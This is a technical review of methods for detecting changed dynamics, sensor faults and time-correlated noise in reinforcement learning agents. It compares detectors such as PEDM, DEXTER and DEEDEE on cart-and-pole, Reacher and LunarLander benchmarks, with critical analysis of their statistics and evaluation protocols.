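Gardille and Ahmad did not test a confidence score on the same task, so their experiment does not show that one would have missed the stronger engine. Their agent might even be an exception to the familiar-state argument, because they included earlier distances, speeds and actions in its state to account for the simulated car's delayed response to the accelerator. A confidence score would also have had access to that history.

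Averaging signed errors would not detect the cart's stronger motor. The model's prediction is off by about 0.02 in one direction after a push to the right and by the same amount in the other direction after a push to the left. A balancing agent pushes about equally often each way, so the average error stays near zero. Squaring the errors before averaging keeps them from cancelling.

### Sampling possible next states

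Haider and colleagues use squared errors in their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). They first record 50 episodes of a trained agent in its normal environment, using 90% of the data to train the model and the rest to set a threshold. The model is an ensemble of five networks, each with its own starting weights and its own bootstrap resample of the data. Given the current state and action, each network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every component of the next state. Training minimises

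$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1} - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

for each component. A network can reduce the second term by predicting a large variance, but the first term then grows, so it does best by matching the variance to its typical error. The predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and differences among the five networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

After the agent acts, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all. It computes each sample's squared error against the actual next state, averaged over the components of the state, and takes the smallest as the anomaly score. So a transition counts as normal if even one sample is close to the actual next state. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum worked best in every scenario.

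If the samples for the cart's velocity cluster tightly around 0.195, an observed velocity of 0.215 gives an error of about 0.02 before squaring. But if the networks predict a standard deviation of 0.01, some of the 1,000 samples will fall very close to 0.215 and the score will be close to zero. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that with enough samples the minimum would approach zero even for anomalies, though they did not see this in practice. Most of their tasks have 17 to 23 state components, and a random sample is unlikely to match all of them.

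The model must receive the action the agent chose. If it received the force the motor delivered, 11 instead of 10, the resulting velocity would look normal. Mittag and colleagues likewise give their detectors the chosen action but no record of how it was carried out.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on a version of the cart and pole, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and two robot arms called Pusher and Reacher. At a random moment in each episode, they changed the robot's mass, scaled or shifted its actions, added noise to them, or applied an outside force. Scaling the actions is similar to changing the motor's strength. Severe disturbances changed values by up to 100%. The table gives AUROC for the severe disturbances and includes two simpler detectors that measure the distance to the nearest recorded examples.

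| Score | Cart and pole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to recorded states | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Distance to recorded transitions, including actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PEDM, variance of the predictions only | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| PEDM, prediction error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The cart-and-pole results fit the familiar-state argument. The agent corrected for the disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2%, and Haider and colleagues explain that it never left the states it knew from training. A detector that used only states did no better than guessing, while PEDM's prediction error scored 0.96. On HalfCheetah, where the reward fell by 15%, the states became unusual and the simple distance did almost as well as PEDM.

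The third row is more relevant to confidence scores. It uses the same networks as the fourth row but ignores the next state, so, like an agent's value ensemble, it depends only on the current state and action. It did worse on every task. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in anomalous states. A simpler explanation for the cart is that the states and actions were familiar. Still, the score in this row is the variance of a transition model, and Haider and colleagues did not measure the agent's own value disagreement or entropy.

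With minor disturbances of about 1%, PEDM's AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.58. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because the agents' rewards hardly changed. But by that standard, some of the alarms on the cart were unnecessary, since severe disturbances reduced the agent's reward by only 2%. PEDM detects changes in how the environment responds, whether or not the agent can cope with them.

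PEDM's threshold was hard to set. A threshold equal to the largest error in the clean validation episodes gave an F1 score of 0.92 on the cart but 0.60 on HalfCheetah, where the average error gave 0.83. HalfCheetah's episodes last 1,000 steps and the cart's last 200, so five validation episodes on HalfCheetah include more chances of an extreme error. PEDM also scores each step separately, so noise that is correlated over time is another problem.

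### When the prediction error is too small

Danesh and Fern had already used prediction errors in 2021. Their recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, predicts a distribution for each component of the next observation without using the agent's actions. An ensemble of five such networks detected sensor faults with an AUROC of at least 0.97 on six of seven tasks. For changes in dynamics, it reached only 0.78 to 0.87. It raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps, depending on the task, and Danesh and Fern say these rates would have to be orders of magnitude lower for practical use.

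The same kind of detector did much worse in tests by Haider and colleagues, scoring 0.42 to 0.67. The missing actions may be part of the reason. Haider and colleagues also could not reproduce Danesh and Fern's published results, so the two sets of numbers are hard to compare.

Averaging the prediction error over all state variables can hide a change in dynamics. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes altered environments whose average prediction error looked like ordinary noise, even though the error of individual variables had often changed noticeably. For example, if 20 variables each have a squared error of 0.01 and one rises to 0.05, the average rises only to 0.012. PEDM also averages over the state variables, so it could miss faults that affect only a few of them.

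*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that plan from images using a frozen world model (a learned simulator of the environment). The overall size of the prediction error detected the weakest changes in each setting with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. Another score, which measured the error only in the directions where weak changes tend to push it, beat the strongest alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every score was already near its maximum.

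*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) also triggers an alarm when a world model's prediction error exceeds a threshold. It assumes that the policy lacks confidence wherever this error is high, because the model and the policy learned from the same data. This assumption can fail for the cart with the stronger motor, where the prediction error rises immediately but the policy can remain as confident as before.

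### Unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment

Conversely, a transition model can miss an unfamiliar state when the dynamics are unchanged. Suppose the cart moves twice as fast as it ever did in training, but the physics is normal, so a push still adds 0.195 to its velocity. A model that has learned this predicts the next state correctly and does not flag the state, even though the agent has never practised at that speed.

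Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, call this state-based OOD and distinguish it from environment-based OOD, where the dynamics or rewards have changed. They include highly random transitions in the first category, so it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They argue that uncertainty estimates miss changed environments and that existing transition detectors miss unfamiliar states. They compare the two approaches in four cases:

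| Value estimates | Transition, judged by training | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Unlikely | OOD |
| Uncertain | Likely | In-distribution |
| Certain | Unlikely | OOD |
| Certain | Likely | In-distribution |

The third row includes the cart with the stronger motor. Prashant and colleagues attribute the second row to value uncertainty propagating backward from later states. In every row, the verdict matches the transition column, so value uncertainty is redundant in this table once a detector can correctly judge how likely a transition was. A model that generalises well would label the fast-moving cart in-distribution, so the table only covers unfamiliar states if the detector assigns a low probability to transitions from them.

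Their own detector is meant to do this. It consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a short code and then rebuild it with the current state as context. They should rebuild rarely seen transitions badly. But because they receive the next state as an input, they might rebuild a familiar velocity of 0.215 well even when it should not have followed the previous state.

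Prashant and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction. They record reconstruction errors during normal running, sort them, and take the value a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors exceed that value, and they state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$.

With $\delta = 0.05$, only 5% of normal errors lie below the threshold, so a single autoencoder would flag about 95% of normal steps. It would also flag at least 95% of anomalous steps if anomalous errors tend to be no smaller than normal ones, but the calibration data contain no anomalies, so they cannot guarantee this. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that the false-positive rate is high and use five autoencoders to reduce it. Requiring all five to agree can also lower the detection rate, to 75% if each misses a different 5% of the anomalies.

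Normal data can instead put a limit on false alarms, provided new normal steps resemble the recorded ones. With $\delta = 0.95$, a single autoencoder flags about 5% of normal steps, but the stated guarantee for anomalies is also only 5%.

This problem does not affect their AUROC results. They compared their detector with PEDM and two confidence scores, DropConnect and UBOOD with dropout. The table covers episodes with randomly altered physical parameters. For example, gravity on the cart was set between 0.1 and 50 instead of the normal 10.

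| Detector | LunarLander | Ant | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional autoencoders | 0.714 | 0.860 | 0.696 | 0.737 |
| PEDM | 0.632 | 0.853 | 0.700 | 0.647 |
| UBOOD | 0.583 | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| DropConnect | 0.548 | 0.641 | 0.625 | 0.750 |

Both transition detectors beat both confidence scores on the first three tasks. On the cart task, DropConnect came first and PEDM last. Confidence scores can therefore detect changed physics, at least when the changes are as large as these. The cart result is evidence against the claim that uncertainty estimates cannot detect environment-based OOD at all.

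Random changes to the agent's actions would have tested the familiar-state argument more directly, but Prashant and colleagues reported no such results for either confidence score, saying neither method was designed to detect these changes. They also reported no results for PEDM on unfamiliar states, so their claim that PEDM misses such states remains untested. On unfamiliar states in the normal environment, UBOOD scored 0.755 to 0.877, close to the autoencoders' 0.771 to 0.936, and outscored them on Pendulum.

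### Frozen critics and changing values

In their work on safe domain randomization, Danesh and colleagues argue that the variance of an ensemble of critics must reveal changed dynamics. Let $\phi$ be a physical parameter such as mass, $Q_\phi$ the true value function of the agent's policy under that parameter, and $\phi'$ a value outside the training range. They state that

$$\max_{s,a} \left| Q_{\phi'}(s,a) - Q_\phi(s,a) \right| \ge C\,|\phi' - \phi|$$

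for a positive constant $C$, and conclude that ensemble variance will reliably detect the gap.

The proof starts with a correct upper limit on how much a change in the parameter can alter the critic's training target, but then wrongly uses that limit as a minimum. The target may not change at all. For example, if a task gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, whatever the agent does, then with a discount factor of 0.99 every Q-value is 100 for any motor, mass or gravity.

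Even when the gap is real, it is a gap between the correct values for two environments. A critic trained in the second environment would learn the new values, but a critic frozen at deployment keeps its old estimates. Danesh and colleagues' own formula for the average squared error of an ensemble makes this visible:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (Q_k - Q_{\text{true}})^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu - Q_{\text{true}})^2$$

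Here $\mu$ is the mean of the $K$ estimates and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. Suppose three critics estimate 99, 100 and 101 in a state whose true value is 100. The variance is 0.67 and the second term is zero. If the motor changes and the true value falls to 90, the mean is wrong by 10 and the second term rises to 100, but the critics still give the same estimates in that state, so the variance is still 0.67.

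The theory therefore depends on the special training, which penalises critics for matching their targets on data from an altered simulator. The penalty is proportional to $e^{-m^2/(2 \times 0.01^2)}$, where $m$ is the critic's error. This exponential falls from 1 at $m = 0$ to about four millionths at $m = 0.05$. In tasks with returns in the thousands, a critic could avoid almost all of the penalty with a negligible error.

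The familiar-state argument also applies to this training, because the critics receive only a state and an action. A critic must give the same output for any state-action pair that occurs in both data sets. The ensemble can therefore agree under normal physics and disagree under altered physics only if the altered physics leads to different states or actions.

Danesh and colleagues tested fixed critics on mid-episode changes. They trained HalfCheetah critics on normal data with friction of 0.5 and penalised them on data with friction of 0.6. When friction jumped to 0.8 partway through an episode, the variance rose sharply above its normal range. Three other methods showed no reliable rise, but their training had included data with friction of 0.8. The condition was therefore not new for those methods, and the lack of a reliable rise was not a failure.

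A fairer comparison tested agents on the simulated four-legged robot ANYmal, using masses and friction levels outside their training range. Ordinary PPO critics gave heavily overlapping variances for familiar and unfamiliar conditions, while the specially trained critics separated the two clearly. However, the penalty data used to train those critics varied the same two parameters, so the test does not show whether they would react to a change that the designers had not thought to simulate, such as a stronger motor.

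## Noise that is correlated over time

A smudge on a camera lens does not change the dynamics, and it may not make any single reading unusual. Suppose a camera measures the pole's angle, normally with an error of about 1 degree in a random direction at each step. An agent trained on these readings has seen many errors of that size. A smudge might make the camera report an angle 1 degree too far to the right for thirty steps in a row, and only that run of errors would be new to the agent.

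Nasvytis and colleagues built a set of tests around noise that is correlated over time. None of the detectors they tested uses the agent's own network, so any conclusion about network confidence scores has to be inferred. A short calculation is enough to do this for a network that receives one reading at a time.

### What a single reading can reveal

The usual model of such errors is autoregressive noise, in which each error consists of a fraction of the previous error plus a new random part:

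$$Y_t = \varphi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\varphi$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With $\varphi = 0$, the errors are independent, which makes them white noise. With $\varphi = 0.95$, an error of 2 degrees shrinks on average to 1.9 degrees after one step and about 1.2 degrees after ten.

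The new part is independent of the old error, so their variances add. If $V$ is the long-run variance of $Y_t$, then $V = \varphi^2 V + \sigma^2$, which gives

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

At $\varphi = 0.95$, the variance of $Y_t$ is about $10.3\,\sigma^2$. The typical error is 3.2 times as large as in white noise made from the same $\varepsilon_t$, and a per-step score might react to the size alone. To test only the effect of correlation, researchers have to multiply $\varepsilon_t$ by $\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$, about 0.31 here, which brings the variance of $Y_t$ back to $\sigma^2$.

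After this rescaling, each single error has the same normal distribution as in white noise. A per-step score depends on one observation, which is the true state plus the error. As long as the noise does not influence which states the agent visits, the observation and any score computed from it have the same distributions as under white noise. A random anomalous step then scores higher than a random normal one half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. This is true of ensemble variance, entropy and learned confidence heads, and a better network or more training data would not change it.

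Delayed observations cause the same problem. Mittag and colleagues include them as an anomaly in their test suite, OOD-RL-Bench, by replacing each recorded observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. They expect detectors that evaluate states one at a time to miss the delay, because every delayed observation is a real state from normal operation.

### When the agent reacts to the noise

A working agent acts on its readings, which can break the assumption about the states it visits. White noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree largely cancels out over time, so the average of ten consecutive errors has a standard deviation of 0.32 degrees. For rescaled noise with $\varphi = 0.95$, that figure is 0.92 degrees. The agent therefore spends stretches of time balancing the pole around an angle that it misreads as upright.

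If the angle reading is 1 degree too far to the right, the agent holds the pole 1 degree to the left of the true upright. A pole leaning left stays up only if the cart keeps accelerating left, so the cart drifts that way. After 100 steps, or two seconds, it would be about a third of a unit from where it started, on a track that extends 2.4 units each way. A per-step score could eventually react to the unusual position, which is a consequence of the noise, but an agent that also observes its position would probably correct the drift first.

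Some evidence suggests that correlated noise harms agents. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with noisy observations and measured how strongly the observations depended on readings from two or more steps earlier. Strong white noise lowered returns but created little such dependence. Autoregressive noise created more, and returns fell as the dependence grew. On the cart and pole, runs with weak dependence earned 200 to 250, and runs with strong dependence earned less than 100. But the noise formula keeps the variance of $\varepsilon_t$ fixed, so more strongly correlated noise was also larger, and the results do not show how much of the harm came from the correlation.

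### Noise that skips a step

Some networks have a memory or receive several recent frames, so their scores can depend on more than one reading. With rescaled one-step noise at $\varphi = 0.95$, the difference between two neighbouring errors has a variance of $2(1-\varphi)\sigma^2 = 0.1\,\sigma^2$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ for white noise, so the noise changes about 4.5 times less from step to step. A network that receives two frames could respond to this difference, but its confidence would not necessarily fall. If it was trained on jumpy readings, its confidence might even rise on smoother ones.

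A small change to the formula hides the correlation from any detector that sees only pairs of neighbouring steps:

$$Y_t = \varphi Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

Each error now depends on the error two steps earlier. The even-numbered steps form one chain and the odd-numbered steps another, and the two chains share no random draws. Neighbouring errors belong to different chains, so they are independent, while errors two steps apart have a correlation of $\varphi$. The variance is again $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$. After rescaling, two neighbouring errors have the same joint distribution as two errors from white noise, so any score computed from such a pair has an AUROC of 0.5, provided again that the agent's states do not change.

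This applies to transition models such as PEDM, which use the current observation, the action and the next observation. An agent without memory chooses its action using only the current observation, so the action adds no information about earlier errors.

Adding frames to the network's input raises the limit but does not remove it. A network that receives $m$ consecutive frames cannot detect noise in which each error depends only on the one $m$ steps earlier, because no two frames in its input are that far apart. An Atari agent with the usual four stacked frames would therefore not detect four-step noise.

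### Three tests with changing correlation

Nasvytis and colleagues used both kinds of noise in three settings:

- **ARTS** (Autoregressive Time Series) has no real task. The underlying state is constant, and the agent's observation is a single number consisting of the noise.
- **ARNO** (Autoregressive Noised Observation) adds separate noise to each component of the observation after the environment has moved to its next state. This is a sensory anomaly, like a faulty camera.
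- **ARNS** (Autoregressive Noised State) adds the noise to the state itself before the environment computes the next one, which changes the dynamics.

Noise is present from the start of every episode in all three settings. At a random step, it changes from white to one-step or two-step noise and stays that way until the episode ends. In ARNO and ARNS, each agent also trained with white noise of the same strength, so only the correlation is new to it. The researchers chose three noise strengths by how much they reduced the reward relative to an agent trained without noise: about 1% for light noise, 25% for medium noise and 50% for strong noise.

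The tests isolate correlation only if the variance stays constant. Nasvytis and colleagues write that they change the correlation structure of the noise "but not its magnitude". However, they generated the noise with the software library statsmodels, and *Source code for statsmodels.tsa.arima_process*, by josefpktd, shows that the generator's scale setting fixes the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_t$, not $Y_t$. At $\varphi = 0.95$, the value in the paper's illustrations, the variance would therefore rise tenfold unless the researchers rescaled the noise, and the paper does not describe such a step.

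The ARTS results suggest that the correlated noise was rescaled to keep its variance the same. Observations in ARTS are pure noise, so under white noise the best prediction is always the average, and the prediction error is the noise itself. If the errors had become 3.2 times larger, an anomalous error would have exceeded a normal one in about 81% of comparisons. PEDM scored 0.51 for one-step noise and 0.50 for two-step noise, as expected if the variance had not changed.

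### Ten readings at a time

Nasvytis and colleagues designed a detector called DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) that looks at longer stretches. It needs recordings of normal running but nothing from the agent's network, and it works as follows:

1. Cut the recorded observations into windows of ten steps.
2. For each component of the state, such as the pole's angle, compute a long list of statistics for every window. They include the minimum, the median, the number of peaks, the strength of different frequencies and the correlation between readings one or more steps apart.
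3. Fit an isolation forest to these statistics, with a separate forest for each component. An isolation forest consists of many random trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a statistic and splits the windows at a random value. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits, and that gives it a high anomaly score.
4. During use, compute the same statistics for the latest ten observations, score them with the forests and average the scores over the components.

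Ten readings give only a rough estimate of correlation. Even for white noise, the estimate is typically off by about 0.3, so ten readings are usually, but not always, enough to distinguish a correlation of zero from one of 0.95.

The table gives AUROC for ARTS and ARNO. Acrobot is a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

| Setting | PEDM, one-step | PEDM, two-step | DEXTER, one-step | DEXTER, two-step |
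|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Cart and pole, light | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Cart and pole, medium | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cart and pole, strong | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Acrobot, light | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Acrobot, medium | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Acrobot, strong | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Reacher, light | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
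| Reacher, medium | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Reacher, strong | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

The Reacher rows fit the calculation well. PEDM uses pairs of neighbouring observations, so it can detect one-step noise but not two-step noise. Its low scores for one-step noise on the other tasks are harder to explain, because neighbouring observations were correlated there too. Other sources of prediction error may have hidden the effect on those tasks.

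These numbers are slightly inflated because Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a useless score averages a little above 0.5. More importantly, the reported value does not show whether PEDM's errors on Reacher rose or fell. One-step noise makes neighbouring readings more alike, so a model that predicts the next reading from the current one could do better than usual. If the score were the size of the jump between two errors, an anomalous step would outrank a normal one in only 14% of comparisons at $\varphi = 0.95$. Nasvytis and colleagues would report this as 0.86, even though an alarm that sounds when the error is large would stay silent.

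The alarm times on Reacher suggest the opposite. A version of PEDM that adds up unusually large errors raised the alarm after about 20 steps of one-step noise. If it counted only large errors, as the paper describes, the errors must have grown. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

In the ARNS setting, DEXTER scored 0.73 to 0.88 on the cart and pole, compared with 0.56 to 0.66 for PEDM. Scores on Reacher were lower, at 0.51 to 0.70 for DEXTER and 0.50 to 0.55 for PEDM. The calculation for single readings does not apply here, because noise added to the state remains in it and builds up. If nothing pulled the state back, ten steps of white noise would typically shift it by $3.2\,\sigma$, and ten steps of rescaled one-step noise by $9.2\,\sigma$. A per-step score is therefore more likely to detect this kind of noise than a faulty sensor, although a competent agent would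 again counteract some of the shift.

### Where PEDM did better

DEXTER scored lower than PEDM in only two of the tests with correlated noise, both with one-step noise on Reacher. It scored 0.67 against PEDM's 0.81 with light noise in the observations, and 0.51 against 0.55 with medium noise in the state, where neither detector was useful.

The result reverses for severe, abrupt changes in physics. Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on Haider and colleagues' disturbances, and PEDM had the higher AUROC in nine of ten severe cases, often by a wide margin. For example, it scored 0.94 to DEXTER's 0.64 when the cart's actions were severely scaled. DEXTER was ahead in nine of ten minor cases, with scores of 0.71 to 0.76.

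One reason is that a single step of badly altered physics can produce a large prediction error, while just after a change, a ten-step window still contains mostly normal readings. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors but did not test this.

### Adding up small deviations

DEXTER's score has a memory of ten steps, but a threshold on that score still judges each window separately. DEXTER+C adds the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The rule adds up how far the scores exceed their normal average:

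$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

Here $A_t$ is the latest DEXTER score, $\bar A$ is the average score on clean data, and $S_t$ is the running total. Scores above $\bar A$ increase the total and scores below $\bar A$ reduce it. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of low scores cannot delay a later alarm. The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold.

Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold by running the rule on clean episodes, recording the highest total in each, and choosing the value that only 1% of these maxima exceed. They therefore aim for a false alarm in 1% of episodes rather than 1% of steps.

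Suppose clean scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an anomaly raises the average to 0.6. A single anomalous score exceeds a clean one only 76% of the time. If the clean scores were independent and episodes lasted 200 steps, the threshold for the total would be about 4. The total rises by an average of 0.1 per step after the anomaly begins, so the alarm would sound after roughly 40 steps.

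The published pseudocode resets the total to zero during use but not when it sets this threshold, which would make the threshold too low. Without resets, the total can fall far below zero and then has further to climb, so its highest values are smaller. In the example, the threshold would be about 3.6 instead of 4, and about 2% of clean episodes would set off the alarm instead of 1%.

Mittag and colleagues' version in OOD-RL-Bench also subtracts a small slack term at every step, which pulls the total back toward zero during normal running. Without slack, the total wanders further the longer an episode lasts, and the threshold has to rise with it. However, a shift smaller than the slack term never adds up to an alarm.

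In the ARTS tests, DEXTER+C raised the alarm after an average of 20 steps for one-step noise and 28 for two-step noise. PEDM with the same rule, PEDM+C, averaged 200 steps, the length of the episode, so adding up its scores didn't help. On the cart and pole with noisy observations, DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps and PEDM+C took 79 to 199. Both still had difficulty with two-step noise on Reacher, where DEXTER+C took 72 to 197 steps and PEDM+C almost never raised an alarm.

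For severe changes to the cart's physics, PEDM+C had average delays of one to three steps, compared with at least 50 for DEXTER+C. On Reacher, however, PEDM+C had an average delay of more than 190 steps for three kinds of severe change, even though its AUROC was 0.95 to 0.98. A few very large errors in clean episodes may have made the threshold too high to reach. So a high AUROC for a confidence score would not guarantee a prompt alarm either, even with a cumulative sum.

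### Two statistics instead of hundreds

DEXTER computes 794 statistics for every window and every component. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the ten-step windows and the isolation forests but use only two statistics. One is the average of the ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading $x_w$ is to the other readings $x_i$ in a window of $w$ steps:

$$k = s\,\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i}(x_w - x_i)^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

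The constants $s$ and $\ell$ control how quickly the similarity falls as the readings move apart. The researchers fixed $s$ at 1.5 and tuned $\ell$ on 100 validation episodes. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three noise levels.

| Setting | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations, cart and pole, one-step | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Noisy observations, cart and pole, two-step | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
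| Noisy observations, Reacher, one-step | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Noisy observations, Reacher, two-step | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Noisy state, cart and pole, one-step | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Noisy state, cart and pole, two-step | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Noisy state, Reacher, one-step | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Noisy state, Reacher, two-step | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

DEEDEE's largest gains are on Reacher, where DEXTER was weakest. Its average AUROC is about 0.05 higher than DEXTER's across all the settings with noisy observations, and about 0.09 higher with noisy states. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

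Aljaafari and colleagues state that DEEDEE beat PEDM in every test with noisy observations, but with strong one-step noise on Reacher, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. Their scores for PEDM and DEXTER match those of Nasvytis and colleagues to two decimal places. These scores were probably taken from the earlier paper, so the comparison may include small differences in how the two groups ran the tests.

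Neither of DEEDEE's statistics measures correlation directly, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why it detects correlated noise. A partial explanation is that averaging ten errors mostly cancels white noise but not correlated noise. At $\varphi = 0.95$, the average of a window therefore strays about 2.9 times as far from its normal value as it would with white noise. If the score were the distance of that average from normal, the AUROC for rescaled one-step noise would be 0.79. On the cart and pole with noisy observations, a version of DEEDEE that used only the average scored 0.80 at all three noise levels.

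For two-step noise the same calculation gives only 0.72, but the version with only the average scored 0.80 to 0.87. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the agent's reactions to the noise. The similarity measure also depends on the noise's correlation. Its sum of squared differences averages $18\,\sigma^2$ for white noise, about $11\,\sigma^2$ for two-step noise and about $4\,\sigma^2$ for one-step noise.

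Like DEXTER, DEEDEE is weak at detecting abrupt changes in physics. Under severe disturbances on Reacher, it scored 0.65 to 0.72, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 in four of the five cases.

### Applying this to an agent's own confidence

There still seems to be no published test of a network confidence score on noise that changes only in its correlation. Aljaafari and colleagues compared DEEDEE only with outside detectors. Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in 2026, including DEXTER and DEXTER+C, but none was a score from the agent's network.

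In the closest later work, *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, then checks whether the two observations before the current one help explain the remaining error. If they do, the current observation no longer contains everything needed to predict the next one. The score is the share of the remaining error that the earlier observations remove.

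Mysore tested this on 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, adding one-step noise to recorded episodes at values of $\varphi$ from 0 to 0.9. The score rose reliably with $\varphi$ in seven combinations, mostly simulated robots with many state components, and fell in eight. Mysore attributes the falls to the first prediction, which in tasks with few components absorbs the signal that the second step is supposed to find. Even the seven increases may partly reflect larger noise rather than stronger correlation, because the noise was not rescaled and its variance grew about fivefold over the range of $\varphi$. Access to earlier observations therefore does not guarantee that a detector will notice correlated noise.

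An operator could also add memory outside the network by tracking an agent's confidence over time. Suppose a per-step score grows with the square of the error in the reading. A single score is uninformative, but correlated errors produce runs of high and low scores. With rescaled one-step noise at $\varphi = 0.95$, the average of ten scores varies about 2.7 times as much as it does with white noise. An alarm triggered by unusually high or low averages could detect the correlation without any change to the agent.

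This would work only if the confidence score responds to the size of the errors. PEDM+C fails on ARTS because PEDM keeps only its smallest sampled error. Nearly any reading within the normal range therefore gets a score close to zero, and adding up such scores recovers little. An ensemble of value networks that gives similar estimates for every plausible pole angle would have the same problem.

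## Fifteen detectors compared on the same trajectories

The results so far are hard to compare because each research group trained its own agents and chose its own anomalies. In July and November 2026, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew published two studies that ran every detector on the same recorded episodes. The studies test a score related to network confidence, the disagreement of an ensemble that predicts transitions, but no confidence score from an agent's own network. They also show how a flawed test can credit a detector with finding anomalies that don't exist.

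### Nine anomalies on one lander

In the July study OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues trained one deep Q-network to land a rocket in LunarLander. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes and tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine anomalies. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and every anomaly began at step 166.

Five of the anomalies alter the recorded observations after the flight. They add noise, set random readings to zero, shift and spread all the readings (a regime switch), replace each reading with an earlier one (an observation delay), or shuffle some readings in time (a correlation break). The agent never receives the altered readings, so it can't react to them as it would to a real sensor fault.

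The other four act during the flight. A stuck actuator repeats an earlier engine command. Dynamics scaling multiplies the change in state at each step by a constant, and gradual drift raises that multiplier over 200 steps. Action-conditioned dynamics applies the scaling only when the agent fires its main engine.

### Anomalies in clean episodes

Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over every clean episode, and a fault at step 166 has no effect. Every score after step 166 is higher than every score before it, so a before-and-after comparison gives an AUROC of 1. Matched-time evaluation instead compares the scores after step 166 with those from the same steps of a clean twin episode, run with the same random seed. The two sets of scores are identical, so the AUROC is 0.5.

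The choice of comparison made a large difference to the scores. One detector estimates Lyapunov divergence, the rate at which neighbouring trajectories move apart. Its average AUROC fell from 0.901 in the before-and-after comparison to 0.539 with matched times. The same detector scored 0.812 when Mittag and colleagues labelled everything after step 166 of clean episodes as anomalous. The average AUROC of PEDM, Haider and colleagues' ensemble of transition models, fell less with matched times, from 0.935 to 0.874.

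Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. A detector based on how rare each state is in the clean data scored 0.376 on the clean episodes with false labels, because its outputs tended to fall as the flight went on.

In the November study, Mittag and colleagues repeated the check on fifteen detectors, and eight of them appeared to detect anomalies that did not exist. The eight included PEDM but not ensemble disagreement, which had scored about 0.67 on the same check in July, so the drift seems to depend on the agent and the environment. The choice of protocol also changed a conclusion about detector design. In a pilot with one policy and no matched times, giving a detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, but in the full study the gain was only 0.01.

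A network confidence score would probably drift too, because the expected return changes as the lander approaches the pad and the spread from dropout can grow with the size of the Q-value. Comparing early and late steps could make this drift look like detection.

### The July ranking

The table gives averages over the nine anomalies. A detector that never raised the alarm would have a delay of 334 steps.

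| Detector | What it measures | Matched-time AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of recent observations | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the state in clean data | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding the observation | 0.705 | 130 |
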